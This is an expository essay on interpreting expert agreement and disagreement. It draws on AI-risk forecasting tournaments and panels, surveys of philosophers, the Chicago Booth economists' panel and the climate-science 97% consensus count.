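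Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares. If at least three of the five said by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

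The groups reacted just as differently to the idea of a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030. It would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2%, but again leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics' low estimates evidently didn't depend on anyone solving alignment in theory.

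Some popular topics were poor cruxes for both groups, such as whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Another was whether at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations would show AI models pursuing the instrumental goals that instrumental convergence predicts. The concerned group thought such demonstrations 65% likely and the sceptics 14%, but the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk. One concerned participant thought that such a result wouldn't be very hard to produce. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, so the problem was probably with this test of it. Many of the rankings could also be due to chance, because there were only 22 people and most forecasts were made in ten minutes.

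### Checking the early forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Institute's own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
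|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, and the superforecasters' main mistake was to expect too little change, but this does not show that the experts are also right about extinction. Over the whole set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

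The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people with more accurate short-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so we can't use accuracy on these questions to decide whose view of extinction to trust. The questions also weren't very demanding, since a simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the individual forecasters.

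The surprises about AI weaken one of the sceptics' arguments in the 2023 study, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. They are much weaker evidence about whether killing everyone would be hard or whether people would react in time. Participants had also said in advance that progress in many AI abilities wouldn't greatly change their view of the risk, so they could accept these results without conceding the argument.

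If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which estimate was better. It will favour an extinction estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because both imply that survival is very likely. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

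### The panel of 2026

FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Its panelists don't have to persuade anyone, but some of their views have converged. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months. The scale measures importance rather than danger, though, so the convergence doesn't show that they now agree about extinction.

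The newer forecasts may also have been too cautious. The spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the best AI model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

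In the same survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

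The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters; experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 26 years between those dates reflect a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts.

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition. Combining the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the two medians need not come from the same person, but they imply that AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065.

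The question is also about when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system meets the definition, or before any does. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier LEAP report because of an error involving a question about predicting other people's judgements, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

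## Philosophy: a discipline that lives with open foundations

The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned participants had eight weeks to settle their differences, but philosophers have disagreed about God, free will and morality for more than two thousand years. Philosophers also have unusually good data on their own views, because David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the profession in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work.

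Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to their second survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Everyone got the same 40 questions plus ten chosen at random from another 60, and could choose to answer all 100. Most invitations went to staff in six mainly English-speaking countries, and the rest went to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. The results therefore describe the analytic tradition that dominates English-language philosophy, rather than philosophy worldwide.

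### Near-agreement and open splits

Respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages count both together.

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-sceptical realism 79.5%, idealism 6.6%, scepticism 5.4% | 9.8% |
| God | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 18.2% |

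Non-sceptical realism is the view that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it. Few claims seem safer, and there was a consensus for it among the philosophers who answered, but a fifth of them didn't endorse it.

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. A predictor who is almost never wrong offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. One-boxers point out that people who take only the second box nearly always leave with a million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the second box or it isn't, so taking both leaves you $1,000 better off either way. The puzzle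 raises the foundational question of whether a rational choice is the one that gives you the best evidence of a good outcome or the one that does most to cause it.

The three theories of normative ethics disagree about what matters most in acting well: good character (virtue ethics), duties and rules (deontology) or good outcomes (consequentialism). None of them comes close to majority support among philosophers.

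Philosophers can also agree about a present case while disagreeing about the principle. In a late 2020 survey, 82% of respondents rejected the view that some current AI systems are conscious. For future AI systems, 39% accepted that view and 27% rejected it.

### What the percentages leave out

The figures for Newcomb's problem exclude the about 40% of respondents who skipped it or said they didn't know it well enough. Of everyone who completed the survey, 23.4% were two-boxers and 18.7% were one-boxers. "Other" covers people who engaged with the question but were undecided, found it unclear or preferred a different answer.

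The results for normative ethics are also easy to misread, because about 15% of respondents endorsed a combination of theories and so count more than once. The three theories add up to 99.7%, and the 18.2% who gave other answers bring the total to nearly 118%. Counting only people who chose exactly one theory, virtue ethics has 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4% and deontology 19.7%, so consequentialism moves from third place to second. Another 31 people wrote in "pluralism" and appear under "other", although their view may be much the same as that of people who chose several theories.

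Bourget and Chalmers also tried to correct for selection bias. People who volunteer for extra questions may differ from people who stop at 50, so for each of the 60 additional questions they calculated separate results using only respondents who had been assigned it at random. They then compared the respondents with a database of everyone they had invited. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and women were under-represented by about a quarter. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups moved few results by more than three percentage points. The largest change was in support for the view that true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. Reweighting can't correct for differences that the database doesn't record, such as a greater willingness to take surveys among people with firm opinions.

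The order of the questions affected at least one answer. In the trolley problem, you can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge. Among philosophers who refused to push, 84% of those who saw the trolley problem first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found only one other strong order effect, which may be a fluke.

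### Eleven years of change

Comparing the headline results of the two surveys can mislead even about the direction of change. The headline figure for theism rose from 14.6% in 2009 to 18.9% in 2020, but the first survey covered only 99 leading departments, and the second covered a much broader population with more theists in it. In comparable departments, theism fell to 12.5%.

Most views changed little in Bourget and Chalmers's like-for-like comparison. Support for taking two boxes went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and support for physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, went from 56.5% to 57.4%. One of the largest changes they report is a swing of 6.7 points towards non-classical logic, which gives up one or more standard rules of reasoning. But support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. The swing looks large because support for classical logic fell by almost 12 points,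 and most of that went to "other". Some of these respondents may have endorsed both kinds of logic, which the 2020 survey made easier.

Among people who answered both surveys, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total stays the same if ten people abandon a view and ten others adopt it.

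### What philosophers thought their colleagues believed

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey" that asked philosophers to predict the survey's results (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). The 216 respondents came from the same leading departments whose views they were predicting. Nearly all of them underestimated the share of "other" answers, so the figures below leave those answers out.

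| View | Average guess | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| There is an analytic–synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Take two boxes in Newcomb's problem | 60.0% | 59.6% |

(The analytic–synthetic distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is.)

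Individual guesses were off by about 15 percentage points on average, which is enough to mistake a 65–35 majority for an even split. On four of the 30 questions, the philosophers as a group were wrong about which view was in the lead. Much more often, they exaggerated the disagreement. They underestimated a majority on 16 questions, and on another three they expected a close result where one side had a large lead.

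The average guess for Newcomb's problem was very accurate only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual guesses missed by nearly 16 points, so asking one philosopher would have been much less reliable than averaging the guesses of 200.

Some of the apparent error could come from nonresponse, since only 47% of the 1,972 people invited completed the survey. But philosophers' estimate of support for the analytic–synthetic distinction would be right only if about 32% of nonrespondents accepted it, compared with 71% of respondents, which seems unlikely. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the errors either, because respondents slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views.

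Mistakes like these can sustain themselves. Bourget and Chalmers argue that a community's received wisdom probably depends less on what most members believe than on what they *think* most members believe. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction but leaves it out of an article because she mistakenly assumes her colleagues reject it. Her readers then see another article that doesn't use the distinction, and may make the same mistake about her.

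This should worry anyone who reports a consensus from impression. The people guessing were professionals, and they were guessing what colleagues they could meet at any conference thought about some of the best-known questions in their field. A journalist who has interviewed five AI researchers has less to go on. Insiders in AI safety can make this mistake too. Bensinger also misjudged his colleagues' views, though he expected too much agreement rather than too little. Without a count, a writer can report what the people interviewed think, but has little basis for writing "most experts".

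### Specialists who disagree with the profession

Specialists may be a better group to count than the profession as a whole. Decision theorists, who know Newcomb's problem best, are much less divided over it than other philosophers. In the 2020 survey, 73% of decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% would take one, though the survey included only 48 of them.

Philosophers of religion differ from their colleagues even more. Excluding "other" answers, 78% of them accept or lean toward theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. They made up about 8% of respondents but, by a rough calculation from these figures, three in ten of the theists.

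One explanation for why philosophers of religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God is that they have studied the arguments more closely and found them better than outsiders suppose. Another is that people who already believe in God are more likely to choose the field. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data can't show whether specialising changes people's views or people's views determine what they specialise in. The same problem arises in deciding how much weight to give AI safety researchers' views.

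Self-selection more naturally explains the views on God than those on Newcomb's problem. Many people have religious beliefs before they study philosophy, but few have firm views on Newcomb's problem before university. Decision theorists therefore probably acquired most of their two-boxing during their training, either because a good argument persuaded them or because they adopted the custom of their field. Surveying students before they choose a speciality and again ten years later would show how many changed their minds, but not whether they had good reason to.

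Specialists are also more likely to reject the choice between the listed answers. In 2009, they did so 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for non-specialists. On whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, 39% of specialists rejected the choice. A comparison that leaves out "other" answers, like the one for theism above, hides this kind of disagreement, even though an expert's most useful contribution may be to say that the options are badly framed.

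### Whether philosophy converges on answers

The surveys show how much philosophers agree, but not whether they are getting closer to agreement. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes some progress, but argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as how mind and body are related or whether we have free will. By "large" he means as much convergence as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. He counts the questions that were big at the start of the period, because people tend to stop counting a question as big once it is settled.

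The argument has two premises. The first is that philosophers have not converged much on any answers to their big questions, true or false. The second is that if they haven't, they haven't converged much on the true answers. The second premise is almost a truism, but because Chalmers measures convergence against the sciences, it would fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers had converged a little on truths.

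To support the first premise, Chalmers cites the 2009 survey, in which the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. But a single survey can't show a trend, and he admits he would need similar ones from 1809 and 1909, for the sciences as well as philosophy. He compares two lists of problems instead. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for them in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912. The comparison is suggestive but a little unfair, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research, while Russell was introducing beginners to puzzles that had already resisted solution for centuries.

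The best-known objection is that the successful parts of philosophy become separate fields. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, linguistics and economics separated from it later, so only unsettled questions remain. Chalmers replies that this explains the lack of convergence but does not disprove it. He also thinks the questions that left with the newer fields were only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions in 1809 or 1909.

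Another objection is that scientists have open questions too, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics and how life began. Chalmers agrees, but says scientists have settled enough other questions that the difference from philosophy is still clear.

Chalmers thinks philosophers have converged on smaller claims, especially ones that rule out a specific theory. His example, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen also uses, is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. But when Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about this in 2020, 24% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the justified-true-belief analysis. Some may have had a more sophisticated version in mind, but the result suggests that philosophers agree less than they assume, even on their standard example of a settled question.

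One can also question whether convergence is the right standard. In *What Is Philosophy's Point?*, published in Scientific American, a journalist responds to Chalmers by denying that the point of philosophy is to discover truth. Philosophers are divided on this. In a 2020 survey that allowed more than one answer, 56% chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge. Most also thought philosophy had made progress, with 42% saying a lot, 47% a little and 4% none.

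Even if philosophers came to agree, they might still be wrong. Physicalism is the leading view of the mind, but Philosophy Now's *The P Word* points out that Chalmers, who helped to count its supporters, thinks it is probably wrong. His position is consistent with both survey papers, neither of which treats majority opinion as evidence of truth. Bourget and Chalmers note that people reasonably rely on the prevailing view of scientists about evolution or climate change. Relying on philosophers in the same way would require knowing that their opinions tend to move towards the truth, which Bourget and Chalmers say isn't clear.

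*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes the odd position this leaves philosophers in. Like scientists, they have broken the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, which makes sense only if they can rely on each other's findings. Yet many people doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by taking an expert's word for it.

The view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree may make this easier to live with. In the 2020 survey, 70% of philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward this view, and 19% took the opposite view.

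## Economics: agreement that the public does not see

Economists, like philosophers, agree with each other more than their reputation suggests. Much of what the public hears from them comes from advisers defending a politician's policies, or from media debates that pair two economists with opposite views. A better source is the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which has regularly polled a panel of leading economists on public policy since 2011, now through its Clark Center for Global Markets.

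### How the panel votes

The panellists are senior professors, mostly at top American research universities. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, count 41 of them in the early years, chosen to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. By 2026 there were 45. The Clark Center also has a European panel, and it polls more than 80 economists in all, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*.

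Each panellist responds to a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or gives no opinion. They also rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10. The centre publishes both the unweighted results and results weighted by confidence, in which an answer with a confidence of 10 counts ten times as much as one with a confidence of 1.

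One statement was that new US tariffs on steel and aluminium "will improve Americans' welfare". The Clark Center's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* lists all the votes, and the totals are as follows.

| Answer | Votes | Average confidence | Share of all 43 | Share of the 40 who answered | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 28 | 8.0 | 65% | 70% | 76% |
| Disagree | 12 | 5.8 | 28% | 30% | 24% |
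| Did not answer | 3 | – | 7% | – | – |

Weighting the answers by confidence raises the share who strongly disagreed from 65% to 76%. Almost half of the increase comes from leaving out the three people who didn't answer. The rest comes from strong opponents being more confident than mild ones.

Nobody who answered agreed or was uncertain, so the respondents were unanimous by Dellsén's strict standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result remarkable because economists usually put different weights on efficiency and other concerns. But several panellists commented that the tariffs would help some Americans, and disagreed with the statement because they expected others to lose more. Someone who cares most about steelworkers could accept all their predictions and still want the tariffs.

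### Whether agreement follows the evidence

In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the panel's answers to 80 questions from September 2011 to October 2012. They first counted an answer as disagreement only if it opposed the consensus. By this measure, 6% of answers counted as disagreement, and 32 of the questions had none.

This is a generous way to measure consensus, because uncertain answers never count against it. When the panel considered whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012, 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. That counts as a consensus on Gordon and Dahl's measure, though 54% is barely a majority. They also tried a stricter measure, in which any answer other than the most common of the three (agree, disagree or uncertain) counts as a deviation. By that standard, 30% of answers deviated, which still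 leaves a lot of agreement.

Economists agreed much more on questions they had studied. Gordon and Dahl used their own judgement to sort the questions by how much academic research existed on each. The share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large literature than on those with none, and the share of answers that opposed the consensus was eight points lower. The panel was most divided over whether cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly increase US exports of goods. Its answers split almost equally between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty, and there was little research on fracking at the time.

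Economists agreed almost as much on questions with only a few publications as on questions with many. Questions with a few publications had 23 points less uncertainty and seven points less opposition than questions with none. If agreement grew steadily as evidence accumulated and persuaded economists, the difference between a few publications and many should be larger. Economists may also prefer to write about questions they know how to answer, in which case the literature is partly a sign that a question is easy.

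Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps among the panellists. Those who worked at the same university, or had doctorates from the same one, were no more likely than others to agree. Two panellists who had worked in Washington for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair. Gordon and Dahl also checked whether the same people kept choosing the free-market answer on questions that had a recognisable one, and found a pattern consistent with chance.

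But a test on about 40 people can easily miss a moderate link between economists' politics and their answers, and other researchers have since found one in the same data. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) describes two of these later analyses. Van Gunten and colleagues accepted that economists agree on many issues but found a consistent ideological dimension in their answers, related to their party and department. Jelveh and colleagues predicted economists' politics partly from the phrases in their academic articles, and the predictions correlated with the panel's answers. Gordon and Dahl's finding of broad agreement is therefore better supported than their finding that politics is unrelated to the remaining disagreement.

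### An elite panel and its questions

The panel may know the research well, but it can't represent the whole profession. Javdani and Chang cite van Dalen, who surveyed Dutch economists and found a clear lack of consensus and a significant influence of personal values on their judgements. Van Dalen studied a different country and asked different questions, so these findings don't contradict the panel's results, but they make it risky to report agreement on the panel as agreement among economists in general.

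The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of people. Panellists usually see a draft and can point out problems with the wording. This makes their answers easier to interpret but removes ambiguities that might have divided them. Some questions seem to have been easy from the start. Richard Thaler commented, "Next questions: does the sun revolve around the earth," in the Clark Center's poll on rent control, which covered whether limits on rent increases had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York.

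A small change to a question can matter a lot, as two statements about the US government's 2009 stimulus package show. Sapienza and Zingales report that 92% of the panel agreed that unemployment was lower at the end of 2010 than it would have been without the package, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The first statement would be literally true even if the $800 billion package had created only one extra job. Ordinary Americans gave nearly the same answer to both, with 46% and 43% agreeing, which suggests that they treated both as questions about whether the stimulus was a good idea. Reporting only the first result could lead readers to think that economists overwhelmingly supported the policy.

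Since September 2022, the centre has tried to make the size of an effect clearer by calling it "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" if only its direction is clear. In a later Clark Center poll, 74% agreed that supply-chain disruption from new tariffs and trade wars would make global growth "measurably slower". We can't tell how many of them would have accepted "substantially slower".

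There's no complete list of economic questions from which to draw a fair sample. Gordon and Dahl's 6% therefore applies only to the 80 questions they examined, and a different 80 could have produced much more disagreement.

### When the author's name changes the answer

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge a claim by its content or by who made it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists, on subjects such as globalisation, intellectual property and women in economics. For each statement, they randomly showed participants the name of a mainstream economist, the name of someone less mainstream, or no name.

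Replacing a mainstream name on a statement with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3% on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Removing the name reduced it by 11.3%. Yet 82% of participants said that one should judge a statement by its content alone.

Javdani and Chang conclude that economists are biased by both ideology and authority. The evidence for authority is stronger. On average, participants agreed more with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream economist than when it had no name attached, so even an economist outside the mainstream seems to lend a claim some credibility. Average agreement was higher still when the named economist was mainstream. That could reflect ideology, but participants could also have considered the mainstream economists more distinguished.

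Relying on a name can be rational, since a respected economist has probably checked a claim before making it, but it makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose 40 economists accept a claim. If each examined the evidence separately, they can all be wrong only if all 40 made a mistake. If five examined it and the other 35 trusted them, five mistakes are enough. Counting the economists who agree doesn't distinguish these cases. Dellsén credits this trust with spreading scientific conclusions quickly, but it would spread a wrong conclusion just as quickly.

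The experiment doesn't show that the Chicago panel's agreement is inflated in this way, because the panel's statements don't carry an author's name. But the panellists vote under their own names. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that panellists, with their reputations at stake, may treat a question like an exam and give the answer that fits the published research rather than the policy advice they would offer. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers avoid this pressure.

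### The gap with the public

Sapienza and Zingales asked representative samples of about 1,000 American households 19 of the panel's questions, in slightly simpler words. Zingales sits on the panel and helps run it. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between economists and the public.

| Statement | Public agrees | Economists agree | Economists uncertain |
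|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than car standards | 23% | 93% | 5% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |

The panel was more left-wing on economic policy than the public and trusted both markets and government more. These differences explain little of the gap, which was still 30 points when Sapienza and Zingales compared the panel only with Democrats who trusted markets.

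The gap between economists and the public tended to be largest where economists agreed most with each other. This is partly arithmetic, because the public's agreement was between 23% and 76% on every question, so a nearly unanimous panel has to be far from it, while a divided panel can be close. The relationship was also only weakly significant across the 19 questions. Newer research described in the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions?* still finds that experts agree more among themselves than the public does, and are more likely to express an opinion.

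If people disagree with economists only because they don't know what economists think, telling them should reduce the disagreement. Sapienza and Zingales tried this on three questions by adding a sentence that began "Nearly all economic experts agree that". Agreement with the carbon tax claim rose from 23% to 26%, and with the NAFTA claim from 46% to 51%, but agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

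The comparison is rough because the people who saw the sentence took part in a different wave of the survey, so news between the waves could have affected their answers. With samples of this size, a change of three points could also be due to chance. But if ignorance of the experts' view explained gaps of 45 to 70 points, seeing the sentence should have changed people's answers by much more than three points.

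Many people seem to have rejected the carbon tax because they didn't trust the government to return the money it raised. Economists who call the tax cheaper than car standards tend to assume that the government will return it. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset the cost of a petrol tax by cutting other taxes. Only 17% said yes. When asked why not, 51% said they didn't trust the government to do it, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. Most of the public also recognised that standards have a cost, with 70% expecting them to make cars more expensive. Repeating that economists agree does not address people's doubts about an assumption behind the agreement.

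### AI and the economy

Gordon and Dahl's findings imply that the panel should be unsure about AI's effects on the wider economy, because there is little evidence about those effects so far. The results below are all weighted by confidence. The growth results come from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* (late 2025), and the jobs results from its *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026).

| Statement about the next ten years | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
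|---|---|---|---|
| AI will substantially increase growth in income per person (US panel) | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| The same statement (European panel) | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| AI will substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| AI will harm the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |

Panellists are much less certain about AI than about most subjects. When an earlier Clark Center poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, asked about growth over a longer period, 18 panellists agreed, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. By comparison, the average share of uncertain answers in Gordon and Dahl's data was about 25% (unweighted). Average confidence on the AI question was also lower, at 4.6 compared with 7.4 for the steel tariffs.

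Weighting by confidence makes "uncertain" answers hard to interpret. Caroline Hoxby answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, explaining that she was confident the matter was uncertain. Her vote counted ten times as much as that of either of two colleagues who answered "agree" with a confidence of 1. The weighted share of "uncertain" answers therefore combines people who don't know with people who are sure that nobody can know yet.

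Only 8% of panellists disagreed with the claim that AI will substantially raise growth. On Gordon and Dahl's first measure, that would make the claim almost as uncontroversial as the average question. But fewer than half of the panellists expect AI to have this effect. A headline stating that fewer than one in ten economists doubt the claim would be wrong, because most of the doubters answered "uncertain".

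It is also unclear how much growth counts as substantial. Olivier Blanchard agreed with the statement and thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist expected annual economic growth of 2.5%, half a point above the usual medium-term forecast. Someone who expected 2.5% growth could reasonably choose any of the panel's three main answers.

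The result on high-skilled workers fits Gordon and Dahl's pattern less well, because just over half the panel agreed despite the lack of evidence. In comments recorded by the Clark Center, Chad Syverson says the very early research shows no sign of such an effect. Ivan Werning calls it a reasonable guess based on AI's general usefulness and on supply and demand, but says his confidence is low. A shared theory can evidently make economists lean the same way before there is much data to test it.

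The statement about unemployment has a different problem, which is that the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Erik Hurst points out that when earlier technologies displaced workers, labour force participation fell instead of unemployment rising. A panellist could therefore expect AI to put many people out of work permanently and still disagree that unemployment will rise. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts predicted that if AI progresses rapidly, the participation rate will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and that AI will cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

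The public is much less hesitant. In the Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 14% weren't sure. Pew's question covers a longer period and is about jobs rather than unemployment, so the two polls aren't directly comparable. Still, the public has a firm view on AI and jobs while most of the panel doesn't, unlike on trade and carbon taxes, where economists had a firm view that the public didn't share.

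## Climate science: what a dissenting minority does to a consensus

The best-known figure for expert agreement on any subject is probably that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. The figure comes from a count of research papers rather than a poll of scientists, and it leaves out the two-thirds of papers whose authors didn't mention the cause. Some people see the other 3% as a reason to doubt the conclusion, while Dellsén argues that they make it more credible.

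### Where the 97% comes from

In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues searched a database for peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and collected 11,944 abstracts. Twenty-four volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, rated the abstracts without seeing who wrote them. Two volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-point scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. They initially disagreed about a third of the time, so they compared notes, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements.

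| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |
| Reject | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that a third of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, that 97% of those that took a position endorsed it, or that 99% of all the abstracts neither rejected nor questioned it.

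Leaving out the 7,930 papers whose abstracts took no position is reasonable if their authors were silent because they saw nothing to argue about. A geologist writing about an earthquake doesn't usually state in the abstract that continents move. Cook and colleagues offer this explanation and have some evidence for it. They asked 8,547 authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, and 1,189 of them rated 2,142 papers. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, and more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts were rated as endorsing human-caused warming. Of the papers with a position, 97.2% endorsed it. Only 14% of the authors replied, so this check is useful but not conclusive.

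It is less clear what the 97% endorsed. Of the 3,896 abstracts, 2,910 endorsed human-caused warming only implicitly, for example by assuming that cutting emissions would limit warming. Another 922 endorsed it explicitly but didn't say how much of the warming humans cause. Only 64 called humans the main cause. Legates and colleagues counted only abstracts of this last kind, divided by the total, including abstracts that took no position, and got a consensus of 0.3%. In *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) object that this excludes more than 3,800 abstracts that endorse human-caused warming in other ways. A fairer strict test would apply the same standard to both sides. Nine abstracts put the human share below half, so 64 of the 73 that addressed the size of the share (88%) called humans the main cause, which is still a large majority, but of very few papers.

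People often cite the 97% as a share of scientists, as Dellsén does. It comes from a count of abstracts, so it doesn't quite support that claim, but the true figure is probably close. Of the scientists who took a position in an abstract, 98.4% endorsed human-caused warming. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) reports 90–100% agreement among publishing climate scientists across six studies.

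### The dispute over the count

The economist Richard Tol has no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming, but he thinks Cook and colleagues failed to show it. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (Tol, 2014), he points out that searching for "climate change" instead of "global climate change" finds about four times as many papers. He concludes that their sample is unrepresentative, though he can't say in which direction it is skewed.

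Tol's most quoted criticism is that the consensus is really 91%. He estimates from how often the raters disagreed that 6.7% of the final ratings are wrong. Raters tended to move abstracts towards rejection when they resolved their disagreements, so he applied the same shift to the supposed errors.

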